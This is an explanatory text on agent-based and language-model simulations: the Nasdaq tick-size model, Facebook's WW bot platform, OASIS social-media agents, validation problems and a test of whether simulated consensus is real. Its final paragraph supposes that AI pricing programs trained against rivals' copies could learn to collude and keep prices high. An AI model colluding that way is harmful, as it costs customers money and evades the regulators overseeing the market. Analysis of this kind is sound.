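An *agent-based model* represents each agent separately, unlike a mean-field theory. Its builder specifies what each agent can observe and remember, how it chooses an action, how actions change the surroundings, and in what order agents act. A computer then runs the model from a chosen starting state, and the researcher records the agents' collective behavior. If the model includes randomness, the researcher has to run it many times, because any single run may be atypical.

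*Calibration* means adjusting a model's unknown settings until its output resembles real data. A model of the two booksellers has only two multipliers, and a few observed prices were enough to find both. A model with ten unknown settings, each with five possible values, has nearly ten million combinations, and many may fit the data equally well. Researchers therefore also need *validation*, which means comparing the model with data or events they did not use to calibrate it.

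A *digital twin* is a simulation of one particular system, kept up to date with data from it. A model of the booksellers' pricing that was started on 8 April 2011 and never updated would have kept forecasting rising prices after profnath's price fell to $106.23 on 19 April. A twin updated daily from the listings could not have predicted the fall either, but once it had the new price, it would have correctly forecast bordeebook's next price, $134.97.

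### A rule change on Nasdaq

Van Oort, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* that financial markets suit agent-based models because traders have a limited set of possible actions and leave plenty of data. One of the earliest practical uses was at Nasdaq, the American stock exchange. Its share prices moved in steps, or *ticks*, of a sixteenth of a dollar, and regulators planned to reduce the tick to one cent. CIO Insight's *Case Study* describes how Nasdaq worked with the company BiosGroup for nearly three years to simulate the effects.

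*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes a model that Outkin helped to build. The model had a single stock, whose underlying value changed at random. Some investors received a rough estimate of that value and compared it with the price, while others mainly followed recent price movements. Market makers could also learn from the flow of investors' orders. Some agents had fixed strategies and others used reinforcement learning. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a strategy chosen by a process modelled on evolution.

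Nasdaq supplied records that identified the market maker behind each trade. The team first matched the general pattern of prices and trade sizes, then used the records to infer how individual market makers behaved. The new tick size took effect in stages, starting on 12 March 2001.

| Prediction before the change | Outcome that Outkin reports |
|---|---|
| Prices will become worse at reflecting information | Strong but indirect evidence |
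| Trading volume will rise by 15 to 600 percent | None listed |
| Investors may not gain on average | Some kinds of investor did not benefit |
| Market makers will shift abruptly to other strategies | Clear support |
| Gaps between buying and selling prices may cluster more | Quotes clustered significantly |
| Traders who exploit other people's orders may do better | More traders stepped in ahead of customers |

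The last prediction is easy to understand without a simulation. A trader who sees a customer's bid for 1,000 shares can get ahead of it by bidding one tick more, which costs $62.50 with the old tick and $10 with the new one.

This record is respectable but weaker than it looks, because one of the model's own builders judged the results, several predictions were only that something "may" happen, and almost any rise in volume would have fitted the forecast. Market makers had also changed their strategies in 1997, when Nasdaq cut the tick from an eighth to a sixteenth. A fairer test would have compared the model's forecasts with those of experienced traders who had no simulation.

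### Simulated users on Facebook's real code

Most simulations replace the real system with a simplified version. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a Facebook simulation that ran on the company's real back-end code, which was hundreds of millions of lines long. Simulated users, or bots, sent messages and friend requests by calling this code directly instead of using the website. Privacy controls kept the bots away from real users.

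An adjustable layer between the bots and the platform, called the *mechanism*, controlled what bots could see and do. Engineers could use it to test a new restriction without changing the platform. To study fraud, for example, they trained a scammer bot by rewarding it for finding suitable victims, which were bots that followed fixed rules. They then ran an automatic search for mechanism settings that made victims harder to find without inconveniencing ordinary users. Such a setting could prevent scams even if Facebook could not detect scammers.

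WW also looked for *social bugs*, faults that appear only when users interact. Ahlgren and colleagues estimated that these made up as much as a quarter of Facebook's most serious bugs. At least a tenth of the social bugs, or roughly one in forty of the most serious bugs, had symptoms that a program could detect. Bots that kept messaging each other were enough to find some of these, because a fault would reduce the number of messages sent.

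Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish *platform realism*, which WW had, from *end-user realism*, meaning that bots behave as people do. Platform realism is enough to test for broken privacy rules, but forecasting how Polish parties would respond to a new ranking also requires end-user realism, which running the real code does not provide. Using real code also limits the simulation's speed, because bots that act much faster than people can cause race conditions that would not occur in normal use. Their paper sets out a research programme and does not measure how well WW's findings carried over to real users.

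### A million simulated users

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach, with a simplified platform and more elaborate users. It imitates X or Reddit with up to a million agents run by language models. A database stores the posts and the links between users, and a recommender chooses what each agent sees. The agent then picks from 21 actions, such as liking, reposting or doing nothing. Each agent also has a set probability of being active in each hour of the day.

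The agents did less than their number suggests. In the largest experiment, an ordinary agent had a 1 percent chance of being active at each of 60 steps, so about 55 percent of the million agents would never have acted. Even so, the run took up to a week on 24 powerful processors.

To test the simulation, Yang and colleagues recreated 198 real cascades on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. The typical error was around 30 percent. The simulated posts reached about as many people as the real ones, but through shorter chains of reposts.

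*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) uses OASIS to compare ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. Each of 13,835 agents saw 40 posts at a time. With an unchanged feed, news accounted for 1.1 percent of the agents' likes, comments and other actions. That share was 7.6 percent when two news posts replaced others at random positions, and 40.8 percent when those two posts appeared in first and third place.

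Only the effect of adding posts was compared with a study of people, which found an effect in the same direction. The much larger effect of position has no such support and may partly reflect how language models read lists, since the buying agents in Magentic Marketplace also strongly favoured the first offer. Li and colleagues sensibly present the method as a way to choose ideas for later tests on people.

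### Can an opaque simulation explain anything?

*Bonini's paradox* is that a model becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete. It is named after Charles Bonini, who simulated a business firm in the early 1960s. A perfect copy of a marketplace would behave like the original and be just as hard to explain.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. It is *essentially* opaque if that person could never know them, given the kind of creature they are. A run of OASIS is essentially opaque to any human. Its programmers can inspect any single step, but nobody could follow all the calculations the language model makes over hundreds of thousands of actions.

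A simulation can also produce the right outcome for the wrong reason. In a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, agents with a preference about who their neighbours are end up in segregated districts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, note that such models can show that a cause is sufficient but not that it is necessary. Discriminatory lending can produce the same pattern, so a simulation that matches a real city's segregation does not show what caused it. Itkin's coin tosses, which reproduced Okun's law as well as language models did, illustrate a similar problem.

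But researchers can run experiments on a simulation that they can't run in the world. Investigators of the 2010 flash crash, for example, could not rerun the market with one component removed. Yang and colleagues reran OASIS without its recommender, and posts spread much less. When they made agents equally likely to be active at every hour, the simulation matched the real cascades less well. Both experiments identified a factor that affected the results, and neither required tracing the language model's calculations.

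One of the findings from OASIS shows why such experiments matter. Yang and colleagues gave some Reddit comments an initial dislike. These comments ended with much lower scores among agents than among people, which the researchers attributed to stronger herding by agents. However, the simulated Reddit ranked posts by

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀)/45,000,

where u and d are the numbers of likes and dislikes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed date in 2005. Having ten times as many net likes raises a post as much as being 12.5 hours newer. But for a post from late 2024, the last term is about +13,000 if likes are ahead and −13,000 if dislikes are. If the same formula ranked the test comments, a single dislike would have sent a comment to the bottom of the list, where agents might never have seen it. Running the experiment again with comments in random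 order would separate herding from the effect of ranking.

These experiments reveal causes within the simulation, but the same causes may not operate in the world if the agents don't respond to each change as people or real programs would.

### How well language models stand in for people

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations in which language models represented people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking researchers, paid volunteers or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. About half made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but often compared the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to test a ranking algorithm, for example, researchers need to check how users react to what the algorithm shows them. Evidence that the posts resemble human writing does little to support such a simulation.

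Agreement with known social patterns can also mislead, because the models' training data may have included descriptions of those patterns. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), an earlier version of the review, adds that most of the studies drew their conclusions from a single run. Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of 100 agents that each interact ten times at each of 100 steps, which requires 100,000 calls to a model and would cost about $5 at the lowest OpenAI prices of June 2025. Testing every combination of five settings at five values each, with ten runs per combination, would cost about $156,000.

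*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao et al., 2026) tested language models on 30 classic social science experiments. The best model scored 0.847 when asked directly which way each intervention would shift the result. When models played the participants and were scored on how the group behaved, the best score was only 0.453, so having read about an experiment is not enough to reproduce it.

Matching each person's behaviour separately may not be enough either, as Zheng and colleagues show with a two-player game. Both players choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and they succeed if their second choices match. The first player always repeats their first choice. If the second player cannot see that choice, they also repeat their own, and the pair succeeds half the time. If the second player can see it, a real person copies it and the pair always succeeds, while a simulated person chooses the opposite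 and the pair always fails. In every case, each player chooses 1 half the time. A researcher who compared only these individual rates would find a perfect match, even though the simulation wrongly predicts that sharing information lowers the success rate.

### Six remedies on a simulated platform

Larooij and Törnberg also built their own simulation for *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). They gave 500 agents the characteristics of respondents to an American election survey and let them post, repost and follow one another. About 92 percent of follower links connected supporters of the same party, and a tenth of users held at least three quarters of all followers. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers.

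They then tried six remedies. Showing posts from strangers in chronological order cut the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, but strengthened the association between partisanship and influence. Promoting constructive posts weakened that association and reduced the share of same-party links to 87 percent, but slightly increased inequality. Hiding popularity figures, hiding users' biographies, and promoting posts from the other party each made little difference to these problems.

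Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms" and may come from the basic structure of social media. Their set-up does not fully support this, because half of each agent's feed consisted of popular posts by strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. Removing it greatly reduced inequality. The conclusion is more plausible for party divisions, which remained after the removal. Larooij and Törnberg describe the measured effects as upper limits, because the remedies were more extreme than a real platform would adopt. But the effects could be larger, since each of the four changes to ranking affected only half the feed and real people might respond more strongly than GPT-4o-mini did. The paper calls its findings a starting point and stresses that such simulations are hard to validate.

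### Testing whether a consensus is real

When simulated agents come to agree, they may have influenced one another, or each may simply have returned to an opinion that the language model already held. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, offers a way to tell. The researcher runs the same group several times with different starting opinions, then compares the average opinion at the start, m₀, with the average at the end, m*. If p is the model's own opinion, the theory gives

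m* = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp.

The number κ measures how far the model's own opinion, p, overrides the group's. Suppose p is 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and three groups start with average opinions of 30, 50 and 70. If they finish where they started, κ is 0 and the agents have only averaged their opinions. If all three finish at 10, κ is 1 and the discussion made no difference to the result. If they finish at 20, 30 and 40, κ is 0.5. On a graph of final against initial averages, the slope is 1 − κ. The *bias*, or average change, is κ(p − m₀), where m₀ is the initial average.

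The theory also shows how interaction can magnify a small individual tendency. Suppose that in every round each agent gives 80 percent weight to its neighbours, 10 percent to its own starting opinion and 10 percent to the model's opinion. Because the last two weights are equal, the group settles halfway between its starting average and the model's opinion, which gives a κ of 0.5.

Yang tested groups run by four models on six claims. The table gives the bias, in points, for three of them.

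| Claim | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On debatable subjects, all four models mostly averaged the opinions they were given. On settled facts, groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 agents moved towards the model's own answer, whatever answers they started with. Yang concludes that a 2023 study, in which simulated groups appeared to converge on the truth, mixed up these two processes.

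Yang also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71). Opinions about a flat Earth could have clustered near zero just because the scale ends there. Groups of Qwen agents converged on 71 whether they started at 15 or 90, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting averages.

The line between "real" and "artefact" is less clear than those labels suggest. Yang calls a bias an artefact if its confidence interval excludes zero, but by that rule several biases of about one point on debatable subjects would also be artefacts. The size of κ is more informative than this rule. The formula also assumes that agents stay attached to their first opinions, but in further tests the agents that moved most were attached to their latest ones. In that case, even a weak pull towards the model's opinion would bring agents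 to it if the discussion went on long enough.

A "real" consensus need not be true or resemble a human one. Gemini groups passed the test on the flat Earth topic because they kept whatever average they started with. The test shows only where an agreement came from, so it is a useful check before comparing a simulation with people.

Yang also found that one-to-one tests can wrongly rank models by how closely their groups will agree. DeepSeek agents moved furthest towards a single neighbour's opinion, but groups of six that exchanged written arguments stayed divided. Claude and GPT-5.5 agents moved least, yet their groups nearly agreed. An agent's response to written arguments from a group was a much better predictor, with a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread of opinions across 16 models. These groups had only six to ten members, so the result may not hold for large populations.

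### A twin of competing companies

Pricing software is in one way easier to simulate than people, because a copy of the program can respond exactly as the original does. But getting the copy is difficult. For example, a regulator who wanted a digital twin of an online marketplace where 20 companies use AI agents to set prices would need copies of those agents.

| What the twin would need | Who has it |
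|---|---|
| Each seller's software, instructions, costs and stock | The seller or its software supplier |
| The language models' weights | The models' developers |
| Prices, sales and what each agent could see | The marketplace |
| Customers' response to prices nobody has tried | Nobody, without an experiment |

The regulator would also need regular updates, since programs learn and developers replace their models. The code alone would not show what a program had learned.

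Existing simulations avoided this problem because one organisation held the data. Facebook owned the code that WW ran on, and Nasdaq had records of every market maker's trades. Outkin says such records are generally unavailable and suggests using machine learning to combine many partly calibrated models. That approach reproduced some price data from the London Stock Exchange. But as the bookseller example showed, rules that fit every past price can still lead to different predictions about what happens when a new seller arrives.

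Companies could instead give the regulator sealed copies of their programs, which would return a price for any invented market situation without revealing how they calculated it. The regulator could then remove one seller, add another or change a rule, and run the simulation again. Nobody would have to understand the programs, but each company would have to keep its copy current, and the regulator would need some way to check that the copy matched the program in use.

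Access to such a twin would have to be restricted. Calvano and colleagues' programs kept profits high mainly with the partners they had trained with. If sellers could train their programs against copies of their rivals' programs, the programs might therefore learn to keep prices high before they met in the market.
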